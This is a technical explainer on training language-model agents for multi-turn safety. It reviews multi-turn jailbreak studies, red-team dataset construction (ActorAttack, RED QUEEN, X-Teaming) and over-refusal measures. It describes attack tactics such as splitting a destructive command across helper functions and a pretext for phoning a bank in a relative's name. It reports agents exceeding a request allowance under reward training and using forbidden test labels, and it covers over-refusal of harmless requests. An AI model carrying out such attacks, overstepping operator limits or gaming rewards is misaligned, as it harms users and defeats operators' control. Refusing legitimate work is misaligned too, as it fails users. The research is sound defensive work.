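# Multi-turn and trajectory-level safety training for language-model agents

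## What safety training must cover when a model acts over many steps

Safety training teaches a language model which requests to decline and which limits to keep. For years it focused mostly on single replies, teaching the model to refuse when a person asked for something harmful. A language-model agent is a model connected to tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. It acts, reads the result and acts again, sometimes for a very long time. Multi-turn and trajectory-level safety training trains on whole conversations and task records, and often scores each one as a whole.

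A user might ask an agent that manages files to list the directories under some path, and then to loop through the list and delete each one. Each request is routine on its own, but together they destroy everything under that path. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives this example. The study used a language model to rewrite 365 harmful tasks, each of which a user could state in one message, as sequences averaging 3.19 messages with the same harmful objective. Across six models, the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve the harmful goal) rose by 16% on average when the request was split across messages.

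An agent can exceed its operator's limits even when no attacker is involved. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) gave an agent a batch of computing jobs, a local processor and access to an external service, with a written limit on requests to that service. The software did not enforce the limit, and further requests let the agent finish more jobs. Shen trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on this task with a reward that counted only finished work. The untrained model exceeded the limit in 13 of 48 attempts, and the trained model did so in 36 of 48. The score for verified work rose from 0.675 to 0.908 out of 1. Every attempt met the task's minimum goal, both before and after training, so the agent did not need the extra requests to do what the operator had asked.

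The attack spread over turns and the violation in pursuit of the task call for different behaviour. The agent should stop when it faces the attacker, and the risk to watch for is over-refusal, where it refuses harmless requests or abandons legitimate tasks. The agent with the request allowance should mostly keep working within the limit, because its jobs are legitimate and the allowance leaves room to do them. A model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero but would be useless to the operator. For violations in pursuit of the task, a better measure is the safe completion rate, the share of runs that finish the task with no violation at any step.

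Violations in pursuit of the task also have more than one cause. Shen's instructions stated the allowance in every attempt, so missing information cannot explain the result. It can explain the violations in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), which tested agents under pressure when both an unsafe action and a permitted route to the goal were available. The two conditions differed only in whether the original rules on authorisation, scope and stopping stayed fully available throughout the run. Agents went out of bounds in 62% of 250 runs with degraded rules and in no runs with intact rules. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) removed the permitted route. A documented rule made the user's instruction impossible to carry out, so the agent could only break the rule or stop short. A "persistence harness", software around the model that keeps it working at the task, raised violations from 38.9%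 to 68.8% across three open-weight models, though on only three tasks. Restating a rule may be enough for an agent that has lost access to it, but Shen's agent had the rule and broke it because of incentives, since it gained by doing so.

### The model as a policy, and three ways to train it

A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply, which may include several tool calls. A step is one action by an agent, usually a tool call, and its result. A trajectory, or run, is the whole record from the first instruction to the last action.

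Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy: a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next outputs, given the history so far. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, set this out for agents with tools. In slightly simplified notation, at step $t$ the model sees a history $h_t$ and produces an action,

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The tool returns an observation $o_{t+1}$, and both join the history: $h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$. Everything that training can change sits in $\pi_\theta$. The history carries whatever evidence of harm there is, and in a multi-turn attack no single part of it need look bad. Dai and colleagues give the case of a user who has the agent write one helper function that returns the first half of a destructive command, then another that returns the second half, and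 then asks it to run the two together. The last message mentions only two functions by name. A model that learned to judge the latest message has nothing there to judge.

The feedback from action to history also matters because training methods divide roughly by whether it is present. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, separates fixed dialogues, where the transcript continues the same way whatever the model replies, from interactive tasks, where the reply changes what the model sees next.

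Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example replies or actions. The trainer collects records of good behaviour and adjusts $\theta$ to make each recorded output more probable given the history before it, by minimising $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ over the model's own outputs. In the file-handling case, a suitable record would show the model carrying out the harmless listing as normal, then refusing or asking a question when told to delete everything. SFT is simple and stable and needs no score, but it copies whatever the record contains, including careless steps. It also shows the model only the histories that the demonstrator passed through, so a model that makes a mistake of its own at step 5 may face a history unlike any in the examples.

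Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs. For one history $h$ the trainer supplies a preferred output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$, and the method makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid h)}\right]\right).$$

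Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to movement away from the frozen copy. Pairs can teach the model both when to hold back and when to act. For example, one pair can favor a polite question over a mass deletion after the listing, while another favors deletion over a refusal after a request to tidy one temporary folder. When the two members of a pair are entire runs, however, the comparison shows only which run was better, not which of its forty steps made it better.

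Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is reinforcement learning, and it works on outputs the model generates itself. The model attempts one task $G$ times, a scorer gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, and the method computes for each attempt an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

The update raises the probability of outputs in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the request-allowance task, the group size in one of Shen's training runs. Six stay within the allowance and score 0.7, and two exceed it and score 1.0. The mean is 0.775 and the standard deviation about 0.13, so the two violating attempts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six compliant ones about −0.58. The update therefore pushes the model towards exceeding the allowance.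 The advantages would be the same if the violating attempts had scored only 0.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. Subtracting 1 from the reward of every violating attempt reverses the signs. If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

In this example, each run gets a trajectory reward, which is a single score for the whole run. Basic GRPO uses that score to compute an advantage and applies the same advantage to every step. If a run has thirty sensible steps and one forbidden one, training then encourages or discourages all thirty-one together. Working out which steps raised or lowered the reward is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as runs get longer.

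### The 2024 study of human jailbreaks

The evidence that single-turn training leaves a gap came from chat models, before most of the work on agents. In 2024, several defences had reduced the success rate of automated attacks to near zero on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four of those defences, all built on Llama 3 8B Instruct, against experienced human red teamers, people paid to make a model misbehave. The red teamers used an ordinary chat window, with no access to the model's internals and no limit on the number of turns.

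For each of 240 harmful behaviours, one red teamer had 30 minutes to attempt a jailbreak. If the attempt only partly succeeded, a second red teamer started over without seeing it. A reviewer checked every claimed success. If the reviewer rejected one, a third red teamer tried and a second reviewer judged that attempt. A jailbreak counted only if it passed both human review and a GPT-4o filter. For comparison, the team ran six automated single-turn attacks on the three open defences and counted a behaviour as broken if any attack succeeded. For CYGNET, the closed defence, they used its developers' published figures.

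| Defence | How it works | Human attackers, success (%) | Automated attacks combined, success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Alters internal activations linked to harmful output | 51.7 | 8.3 |
| LAT | Adversarial training on internal activations | 75.4 | 10.0 |
| DERTA | Trains refusal at later points in a reply, not only at its start | 87.9 | 68.3 |
| CYGNET | Closed system that cuts off harmful output | 70.4 | 0.0 (developers' figure) |

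The study's headline result is that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had reported single-digit rates under automated attack. This holds for LAT and CYGNET, but human attackers succeeded only about half the time against RR, and automated attacks already worked against DERTA. Human attackers still did much better than automated ones against every defence in the table. Li and colleagues suggest one reason is that developers often did their refusal training on short, single-turn conversations.

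It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the turns themselves. The human attackers had several turns, but they also had ingenuity, a choice of temperature settings and up to three people per behaviour, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns one-to-one. In their study, 91.6% of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn, but no group of red teamers was limited to one turn, so nobody knows how many of those jailbreaks would have succeeded in a single message. The agent benchmark with the directory-listing example isolates the effect of splitting a request better, since it holds the model and the harmful objective fixed and changes only the delivery. Its average increase of 16% is smaller than the gap between human and automated attacks on each of the three open defences, though that gap ranges from about 20 points for DERTA to 65 for LAT. Splitting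 a request probably accounts for part of the gap in the human study, and human skill for much of the rest.

The study produced a dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, with 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, each labelled with its main tactic. One tactic, a series of turns that seem harmless alone but add up to a harmful request, is the conversational form of the file-handling attack. Several red teamers reported that RR answered anything near a forbidden topic with gibberish and that one such reply spoiled the rest of the conversation. One said of the defences in general that, as a user, they would look for another product. Some of the measured robustness therefore came with a loss of usefulness that a test of attack success alone does not show.

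### Four kinds of transfer

LAT and RR performed almost equally under automated attack but differed by nearly 24 points under human attack. A defence tuned and tested on one kind of attack can therefore do much worse against another kind than it did in testing. Transfer is the improvement that training brings on attacks, tasks, tools or run lengths that were absent from it. Each of these four raises its own question, and the oldest is about attacks: whether a model that has learned to resist one way of splitting up a harmful request also resists a way that was not in its training.

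Refusals learned in chat may not transfer to tool use, where the output is an action. Dai and colleagues note that a model can write a refusal and still issue the forbidden tool call. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,653 tasks whose steps each look legitimate but together cause harm. The same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, carried out the harmful objective in 57.8% of cases inside the agent software Claude Code, 64.1% inside OpenClaw and 74.7% inside IFlow. The weights were identical, so the differences come from the system prompts, permissions and tool handling around them. These figures include no plain-chat condition, so they do not measure the effect of moving from chat to tools, but they suggest that a model's safety can change from one setting to another.

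Safety training may also fail to carry over to new tasks, which matters mostly for violations in pursuit of the task. An agent that respects a request allowance may have learned only to count requests, or it may have learned to look for whatever limits apply. Distinguishing the two requires a task with different limits, so Shen tests agents trained on resource allowances in release workflows where the owner changes the approval rules midway. Rule-breaking can carry over too. A policy trained for task reward on two resource tasks later used test labels in an outside machine-learning benchmark, which the rules forbade. Shen documents this in two submissions but gives no rate.

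The last kind is transfer to longer runs. Li and colleagues' 2026 agent benchmark includes a small test of it, on 70 tasks with Claude-4.5-Sonnet. Attack success rose when they spread the harmful request over more turns, up to ten, and also when they only inserted small, unrelated jobs between the original turns. Those jobs did not disguise the request, so length alone seems to make the model more likely to carry it out. Even if the risk at each step stayed the same, a longer run would give an agent more chances to go wrong, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) observes. If each step carried an independent 1% risk of a violation, 18% of 20-step runs and 87% of 200-step runs would contain at least one. Real steps are not independent, since an early violation can make later ones more likely or leave no further violation to commit. The violation rate on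 short runs is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on long ones, even if the training remains equally effective throughout.

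## Building multi-turn refusal and red-team dialogues

Training a model on whole conversations requires examples in which the model behaves well, but when a red-team jailbreak succeeds, the transcript ends with the model complying. Li and colleagues collected human-written attacks in 2024 but removed every model reply before releasing them, so a trainer still has to supply the replies. Most builders of training data therefore use one language model to attack another, then replace the reply where the target failed with a better one.

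Later work repeatedly uses three collections of this kind. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, built SafeMTData with an attack that they call ActorBreaker and later papers call ActorAttack. Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Red Queen*, released a large set of attacks and a smaller set of preference pairs for DPO. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, introduced XGuard-Train, the largest of the three training sets. *TRACE* (August 2026) still uses models trained on XGuard-Train and on the RED QUEEN pairs as baseline defences.

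### From harmful goals to dialogues

Building these dialogues starts with a list of things the model should not help with. Ren and colleagues sampled 600 harmful instructions from an earlier safety-training set. Rahman and colleagues sampled 10,000 from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests, across 13 risk categories. Jiang and colleagues took questions from another public set, BeaverTails, clustered them by meaning and kept 100 representative questions in each of 14 categories. They then used GPT-4o to extract the harmful action from each question and checked the results by hand, which gave 1,400 actions.

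A long list of goals can contain many near-duplicates. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed near-duplicates from several multi-turn collections and counted 656 distinct goals among RED QUEEN's 1,400, and 1,078 in the 2,037 dialogues of *SafeDialBench* (2025), a test set. The counts depend on how similar two goals must be to count as one, but a builder who skips this check may overestimate how many different goals a dataset covers.

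Some dialogues approach each goal gradually. In ActorAttack, the attacker asks about people, books or organisations connected with a forbidden subject, then moves towards the subject itself. In RED QUEEN, the user claims to be preventing someone else's wrongdoing. X-Teaming varies the attacker's persona and plan for the conversation. Crescendo, an older attack that many papers use for testing, begins with an innocent question and escalates a little at a time.

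The methods also differ in how much the attacker reacts to the target. Llama3.1-70B wrote the RED QUEEN conversations in advance, as templates with a slot for the harmful action. Ten situations at four lengths each give 40 templates, and combining these with 1,400 actions gives 56,000 attacks. The target model receives the finished conversation and writes only the last reply. In ActorAttack, the attacking model first drafts the conversation by playing both sides. It can then reword a message that the real target refuses. If the target does not know the answer, the attacker drops that attempt and starts a new one.

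In X-Teaming, a planner model writes several attack plans, and an attacker model writes each message to the target based on the conversation so far. A verifier model scores every reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). If the score falls, an optimiser rewrites the message and tries again. For XGuard-Train, Qwen-2.5-32B attacked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 with two to five plans for each goal.

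Generating dialogues through interaction is resource-intensive, but it yields conversations with replies from a real model. A template may contain assistant replies that the model in training might never produce. XGuard-Train reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because its assistant replies come from three other models.

| | SafeMTData | XGuard-Train | RED QUEEN preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
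| Size | 1,680 dialogues | 30,695 dialogues | 11,200 pairs, sampled from 56,000 attacks |
| Turns | 5.08 on average | 5.10 on average | 3 to 5; the attack set also has single-turn versions |
| Source of the attacks | WizardLM-2-8x22B against deepseek-chat | Qwen-2.5-32B against three models | Templates by Llama3.1-70B |
| Who labels replies as harmful | A judge model | A verifier model, reply by reply | Llama3-70B with a purpose-written prompt |
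| Place of the refusal | First reply judged harmful | Last reply | Last reply |
| Target reply | Refusal by deepseek-chat | Refusal that gives a reason and fits the conversation | Safe reply by Llama3.1-405B, paired with the harmful reply |

Ren and colleagues give the size of SafeMTData as 1,680 dialogues in their main text but 1,000 in an appendix. Lu, Liu and colleagues, who trained several models on the data for *X-Boundary* (2025), also count 1,680.

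### Which turn should carry the refusal

The hardest decision is where in the dialogue the model should decline. Suppose a man asks a chatbot, in successive messages, how banks check callers' identities, why genuine customers fail the checks, and what a bank does when a customer has forgotten her details. In his fourth message he mentions an elderly aunt and asks what she would need to have at hand for the call. In the fifth he asks for a script so he can phone the bank in her name without her knowledge. Another man might send the same first four messages and then ask how his aunt can formally authorise him to deal with the bank.

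| Rule | Turns 1 to 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5, dishonest nephew | Turn 5, honest nephew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at the last turn of the attack | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Answer |
| Refuse at the first suspicious turn | Answer | Refuse | Already refused | Already refused |

The late rule works well for the honest nephew. The dishonest one doesn't get his script but keeps everything he learned in turn 4. If the earlier answers cause most of the harm, the refusal comes too late to matter. The late rule also trains the model to react to an explicit request, which ordinary single-turn training already covers.

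Under the early rule the model refuses both men. Better training cannot fix this, because the model's reply at turn 4 depends only on the history up to that point, and the two histories are identical. The choice is a bet on who usually sends such messages. Let $p$ be the share of conversations with this history that turn out harmful, $L$ the extra harm from answering turn 4 instead of refusing there, and $C$ the cost of refusing an innocent user. Early refusal pays only if

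$$pL > (1-p)\,C.$$

If one such user in a hundred is dishonest, declining is justified only when $L$ is more than 99 times $C$. When the answer to turn 4 is on every bank's website, $L$ is close to zero and the model should answer. If the answer would do serious damage by itself, the model should decline at turn 4 even if most people asking are honest.

In a red-team dataset, every conversation with this history ends in harm. That makes $p$ equal to 1, so early refusal appears to have no downside and training doesn't reward waiting. The downside shows up in training only if the builder also adds the honest nephew's dialogue, with helpful answers at turns 4 and 5.

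SafeMTData comes closest to a rule based on what the reply reveals, because it places the refusal where a judge model first finds a harmful reply. In the bank example, that could be turn 4 or turn 5, depending on how usable the fourth answer was. A weakness of this rule is that the judge in the ActorAttack algorithm receives the harmful goal along with the reply, so it can identify the fourth answer as part of a fraud, while the chatbot at turn 4 has only a question about an aunt.

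Judges also differ in what they count as harmful. Ren and colleagues compared several on ActorAttack conversations with Llama-3-8B. Ten human annotators judged 80% of the attacks successful by majority vote. The figure was 74% with GPT-4o as the judge, 58% with Llama Guard 2 and 100% with OpenAI's moderation tool. Jiang and colleagues found that Llama Guard matched the human labels on only 49% of a sample of 100 replies. Models often added warnings to a harmful plan, which misled the classifiers. With a new judging prompt, Llama3-70B reached 96% agreement on the same sample. Under SafeMTData's rule, a more lenient judge results in a later refusal or a dropped dialogue, and a stricter one results in an earlier refusal.

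An X-Teaming attack ends when a reply scores 5. To build XGuard-Train, Rahman and colleagues replaced only that last reply with a refusal. In one conversation they print, the two replies before it scored 3 and 4. Supervised fine-tuning on every reply in such a dialogue teaches the model to imitate the partly compliant replies as well as the refusal. Training only on the final reply avoids this, but the model then gets no practice in responding to the earlier turns.

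*MUSE* (2025) also labels the earlier turns of an attack. It generates attacks by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations of a conversation and records the results at each branch. For each turn, the method divides the accumulated risk score by the number of visits, so a high ratio marks a turn from which attacks tend to succeed. Where the ratio passes a threshold, the model rewrites its own reply to be safer, and the two versions become a preference pair. The method makes further pairs from the ends of successful attacks. A safer fourth reply to the nephew could explain how the aunt can make the call herself, rather than refuse. Because the tree contains only attacks, the ratio measures how useful a turn is to an attacker, not how likely the person asking is to be one. The builder still has to estimate $p$ from ordinary conversations.

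Another option is to move the decision out of the chat model. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) annotates dialogues with reasoning about safety and uses them to train a separate moderator. Unlike a bare refusal, the reasoning can record why a turn looks worrying. But at turn 4, the moderator still has only the same evidence as the chat model for telling the two nephews apart.

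Ren et al., Rahman et al. and Jiang et al. each applied one rule throughout their dataset, but the datasets also differ in many other ways, so their results cannot show which rule is better. A fair test would use the same dialogues, change only the turn at which the assistant refuses, and measure both attack success and how the model treats innocent users whose conversations start the same way.

### Writing the reply

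Once the builder has chosen the turn, a language model usually writes the new reply. For XGuard-Train, Rahman and colleagues instructed the model to explain why the last message was unsafe, withhold the harmful information and keep the reply consistent with the conversation so far. A good reply to the dishonest nephew would decline to provide the script, explain that the call would be impersonation and point to the bank's procedure for authorising a relative. The explanation matters because the user has had four helpful answers, and an honest person would not understand what went wrong if the next reply were an abrupt stock refusal.

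*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) deliberately includes more uniform refusals in MINT-Safe, a dataset of 11,270 dialogues with several images each. It adds 500 refusal examples to teach the model a refusal template, including 300 for general harmful questions in which GPT-4o's reply opens with "I'm sorry". A fixed opening makes the refusal unmistakable. Using the same opening across an entire dataset would be riskier, but these 500 examples are a small part of MINT-Safe.

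### Keeping test material out

A low attack success rate means little if the training data overlaps with the test set. Ren and colleagues built their training data from harmful instructions that had already been filtered to remove overlap with HarmBench, their test set. Rahman and colleagues also tested on HarmBench but drew their training goals from a different collection. Using a separate source makes overlap less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two collections can contain the same goal in different words.

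The RED QUEEN split shows why removing identical items is not enough. Jiang and colleagues tested their trained models on 5,539 attacks, about a tenth of the original 56,000, none of which appeared in training. But the training pairs came from the same 40 templates and pool of 1,400 actions, with 20 pairs for each combination of template and harm category. Each template supplied 280 training pairs, and each action appeared in eight on average. A typical test attack therefore combines a familiar template with a familiar action, so success shows that the model can handle new combinations but gives little information about how it handles new pretexts. A stricter split would hold out entire templates and goals.

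Newer benchmarks offer more varied attacks, but they make the overlap problem worse. MultiBreak, from May 2026, contains 10,389 attacks of two to six turns on 2,665 distinct goals. Song and colleagues built it by fine-tuning attack generators over several rounds. They tried each generated attack on several target models, had several judges mark every reply 1 if it was harmful and 0 if it was not, and averaged the marks. They kept an attack if its average was high and its text still matched the original goal. If the marks varied widely across targets and judges, another model rewrote the attack for a second try. They discarded the rest and trained the next round of generators on the attacks they kept.

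MultiBreak contains only the attacker's side, so a trainer would have to generate the conversation, choose the refusal turn and write the reply. Song and colleagues started from goals and dialogues in existing datasets, including HarmBench, SafeDialBench, RED QUEEN and the human jailbreaks of 2024. Anyone who trains on MultiBreak and then tests on one of those datasets needs to remove the shared goals first.

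SafeDialBench would add longer dialogues, of three to ten turns. Several language models generated the data, which then went through human annotation and expert review. The benchmark separately scores whether a model identifies a risk, handles it and stays consistent. Those scores would help in checking where a refusal belongs, but a trainer who trains on the dialogues can no longer use them as a test, and few other sets can replace them.

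### How the data go wrong

The best-documented fault is that one style of attack dominates the data. Rahman and colleagues report attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct without and with training on SafeMTData, which was built with ActorAttack. The rate fell from 79.0% to 21.4% for ActorAttack and from 60.0% to 12.0% for Crescendo, but rose from 85.5% to 91.8% for X-Teaming. Rahman and colleagues suspect that SafeMTData fits its own attack too closely, though the drop for Crescendo suggests that the training carried over to at least one other style. X-Teaming may succeed partly because it adapts and can try up to ten plans for each goal. Testing with only ActorAttack and Crescendo would have missed this weakness.

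Diversity scores are a poor substitute for such tests. ActorAttack, X-Teaming and MultiBreak each report that their attacks are more diverse than earlier ones, measured by how far apart the texts lie in an embedding space. These scores reward variety of subject and wording, so a thousand attacks that all rely on a pretext can score well if their subjects differ, and still teach the model to recognise only a pretext.

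A model trained on RED QUEEN dialogues is at particular risk of learning to distrust the attack's cover story without learning to follow a conversation. When Jiang and colleagues put the whole cover story into a single message, it succeeded against GPT-4o in 64.7% of cases, compared with 87.6% for the three-turn version. Against Llama3-8B, the single message worked better, at 36.8% compared with 13.4%. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from the cover story. A model that learned only to distrust that story would resist new RED QUEEN attacks in tests but do little better against other kinds. It might also refuse to help a worried parent or teacher who is honestly trying to prevent harm.

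Supervised fine-tuning rewards the model for reproducing exact words, so if every refusal opens the same way, the model can lower its training loss by learning the opening and little else. One sign of this is a reply that apologises and then helps anyway, which a scorer that searches for refusal phrases may count as safe. In 100 replies that Jiang and colleagues labelled by hand, a keyword classifier missed 39% of the harmful ones. A judge that reads the whole reply would catch more, and the builder could spot the problem before training by counting the distinct openings in the dataset.

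The attacker model's wording can also reveal the attack. A single model wrote all the attack messages in XGuard-Train. In the conversation that Rahman and colleagues print, the attacker introduces itself by profession, thanks the target for its last answer and then asks for a little more. If most attacks in a dataset sound like this and the harmless dialogues do not, the trained model can learn to refuse based on tone. It would then do well on unseen dialogues from the same attacker and worse on attacks written by people, such as those of Li and colleagues. To check for this, a tester can have the attacker model write harmless conversations in its usual style. If the trained model refused these more often, that would show it had learned the style. The argument against uniform refusals and uniform attackers is mainly an inference from how imitation works, since none of the three dataset papers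 varies either one in isolation.

The last step in building the data is adding harmless dialogues, and it is the easiest step to do badly. Ren and colleagues added UltraChat, a general chat dataset, and Rahman and colleagues added Tulu-Mix, a general instruction dataset. These datasets help the model keep its ordinary skills, but they contain few harmless conversations that approach a sensitive subject over five turns. The model can therefore learn that a long conversation on a sensitive subject always ends in refusal.

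Over-refusal tests detect part of this. After Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SafeMTData, it refused 57.3% of the harmless prompts in one such test, PHTest, up from 13.7%. The tests they used contain harmless prompts, such as a question about how a drug damages the body, but no long harmless conversations, so a model could pass all of them and still refuse the honest nephew at turn 4.

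Matched conversations would expose that failure. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor on MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark that similarly pairs each harmful conversation with a harmless one using the same tools. Pairs for refusal training should match more closely. The two conversations should share their opening turns word for word and differ only where the user's purpose becomes clear, so that the model cannot use subject, length or tone to tell which one it is in.

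## Fine-tuning on multi-turn dialogues without causing over-refusal

Supervised fine-tuning on a dialogue that ends in a refusal makes refusal more likely in that conversation and in others the model represents similarly, because the same parameters produce every reply. If every training dialogue about poison or fraud ends in a refusal, the model can fit the data either by tracking what the user is working towards or by refusing whenever such a subject comes up. Refusing by subject is probably easier to learn.

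Lu and colleagues found that after SFT on SafeMTData, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 27.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 6.8%, and 42.3% of those in OKTest, up from 9.0%. Both tests use handwritten questions that sound alarming but ask for nothing harmful. The questions are single messages, while the training refusals came several turns into a conversation, so the model was reacting to certain subjects or wording, not to the length of the exchange. Its score on HumanEval, a coding test, also fell from 59.2% to 54.3%.

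### The mixing ratio

The usual remedy for over-refusal is to mix the refusal dialogues with ordinary instruction data. For SFT and DPO, Lu and colleagues used one part defence data to two parts instruction data, such as UltraChat. At that ratio, SafeMTData's 1,680 dialogues would be mixed with 3,360 ordinary ones, for a total of 5,040. With 16 dialogues per update, one pass takes 315 updates, each with about five refusal dialogues on average.

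A third of the dialogues teach refusal, but the share among sensitive conversations is much higher. If 2% of the ordinary dialogues, or about 67, touch on a sensitive subject and get a helpful answer, then 1,680 of the 1,747 sensitive conversations (96%) end in refusal. Doubling the ordinary data to 6,720 dialogues would lower that share only to 93%. Replacing half of the 3,360 ordinary dialogues with harmless conversations on the same subjects as the attacks would lower it to about 50% without adding any data. The ratio of defence data to instruction data helps protect general skills, but over-refusal depends more on which harmless dialogues are included.

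### Preference pairs at the last turn and before it

Once the model clearly prefers the refusal in a DPO training pair, the gradient from that pair shrinks towards zero, whereas SFT keeps pushing the probability of the refusal's exact wording towards 1. DPO might therefore be expected to cause less over-refusal.

RED QUEEN Guard applies DPO to the 11,200 pairs described earlier. Jiang and colleagues report that it preserves scores on general benchmarks and cuts the success rate of their own attack to below 1%, but the test attacks share their templates with the training pairs. *TRACE*, an August 2026 paper, tested six existing defences, including RED QUEEN Guard, against seven other types of multi-turn attack. The strongest of the six let through 31.4% of attacks on average, so RED QUEEN Guard let through at least that many. The undefended model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, let through 74.9%.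 RED QUEEN Guard may well help against unfamiliar attacks, but far less than against attacks built from its training templates.

MUSE-D, the defence part of *MUSE* (2025), also trains the model on pairs from risky earlier turns. A pair from the last turn covers only the explicit request at the end of the conversation, so in the bank example it teaches the model to withhold the script at turn 5. If the model also gives a safer reply at turn 4, the dishonest nephew has less to build on at turn 5.

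A rough calculation shows why this can matter. Suppose an attack needs a useful answer at turn 4, which the model gives 90% of the time, and another at turn 5, which it then gives 40% of the time. The attack succeeds 36% of the time. Halving the second probability lowers this to 18%, and halving both lowers it to 9%. An attacker who can rephrase and try again will succeed more often, but will have to get past refusals at two turns instead of one.

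Training on the earlier pairs has its own risk, because the rejected reply at turn 4 is often a good answer for an honest user, and DPO makes it less likely for everyone with that history. The honest nephew loses little if the preferred reply still helps, but if it is a refusal, the problem of refusing too early returns. The benefit on other attacks also depends on whether the risky turns that MUSE's tree search finds resemble the turning points in attacks of a different style. A trainer could test this by using the same search tree to train one model on the final pairs and another on all the pairs, then comparing them on attacks that the search did not produce.

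### Separating harmful from harmless representations

X-Boundary works on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. It builds on circuit breaking, the technique behind the RR defence in the 2024 human study. Lu and colleagues argue that circuit breaking also disrupts harmless exchanges whose representations are close to those of harmful ones.

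Let $R_\theta(x)$ be the representation of an exchange $x$ in the model being trained, and $R_0(x)$ its representation in a frozen copy of the original. X-Boundary uses harmful exchanges $x^h$, refusals of harmful requests $x^r$, and "boundary-safe" exchanges $x^b$, in which a sensitive but harmless question gets a helpful answer. It combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} = \max\big(0, \cos(R_\theta(x^h), R_0(x^h))\big)$$

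$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert R_\theta(x) - R_0(x) \rVert_2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}} = \max\big(0, \cos(R_\theta(x^r), R_0(x^b))\big)$$

The erase loss rotates the representation of a harmful exchange until it is at right angles to its original direction, where the loss reaches zero. The retain loss keeps the representations of ordinary answers, boundary-safe answers and refusals where they were. The separation loss, which is new, pushes refusals away from boundary-safe answers. It acts on refusals because the erased harmful exchanges tend to end up near them. The erase and separation losses dominate early in training, and the weight on the retain loss then grows.

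For the boundary-safe set, Lu and colleagues took up to 500 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and had GPT-4o answer them. They filtered out prompts that overlapped with the OR-Bench test.

The table gives their results for two of the four chat models they trained. The harmful dialogues came from ActorAttack, so the multi-turn training data contained no RED QUEEN or Crescendo attacks. The last column averages the refusal rates on four tests of harmless prompts: XSTest, OKTest, OR-Bench and PHTest.

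| Model and training | ActorAttack success (%) | RED QUEEN success, unseen (%) | Crescendo success, unseen (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 58.5 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 9.4 |
| SFT | 19.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 37.2 |
| DPO | 17.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 26.7 |
| Circuit breaking | 16.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 34.8 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 71.5 | 63.5 | 36.0 | 4.8 |
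| SFT | 52.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 47.2 |
| DPO | 54.5 | 45.0 | 32.0 | 7.9 |
| Circuit breaking | 23.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 47.8 |
| X-Boundary | 25.0 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 7.8 |

On Llama, SFT did better against the two unseen attacks than against the one in its training data. This could be because SFT taught the model to refuse whenever a harmful subject comes up. RED QUEEN conversations name the harmful act openly, so such a model would refuse them. X-Boundary resisted the unseen attacks almost as well while refusing less than half as many harmless prompts, so most of the over-refusal from SFT gave no extra protection here. The larger model trained with DPO refused few harmless prompts but also stopped few attacks. The learning rate for DPO was a fiftieth of the one for SFT, so the gap between them may partly reflect how much each method changed the model.

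X-Boundary still increases over-refusal. On PHTest, the Llama model refused 28.7% of harmless prompts, about twice the original rate. Its refusal rate on OR-Bench stayed at 8.0% after training, but the boundary-safe training examples came from the same source as that test. XSTest and OKTest are better evidence of transfer because people wrote their prompts. Refusals rose from 6.8% to 8.4% on XSTest and from 9.0% to 14.0% on OKTest.

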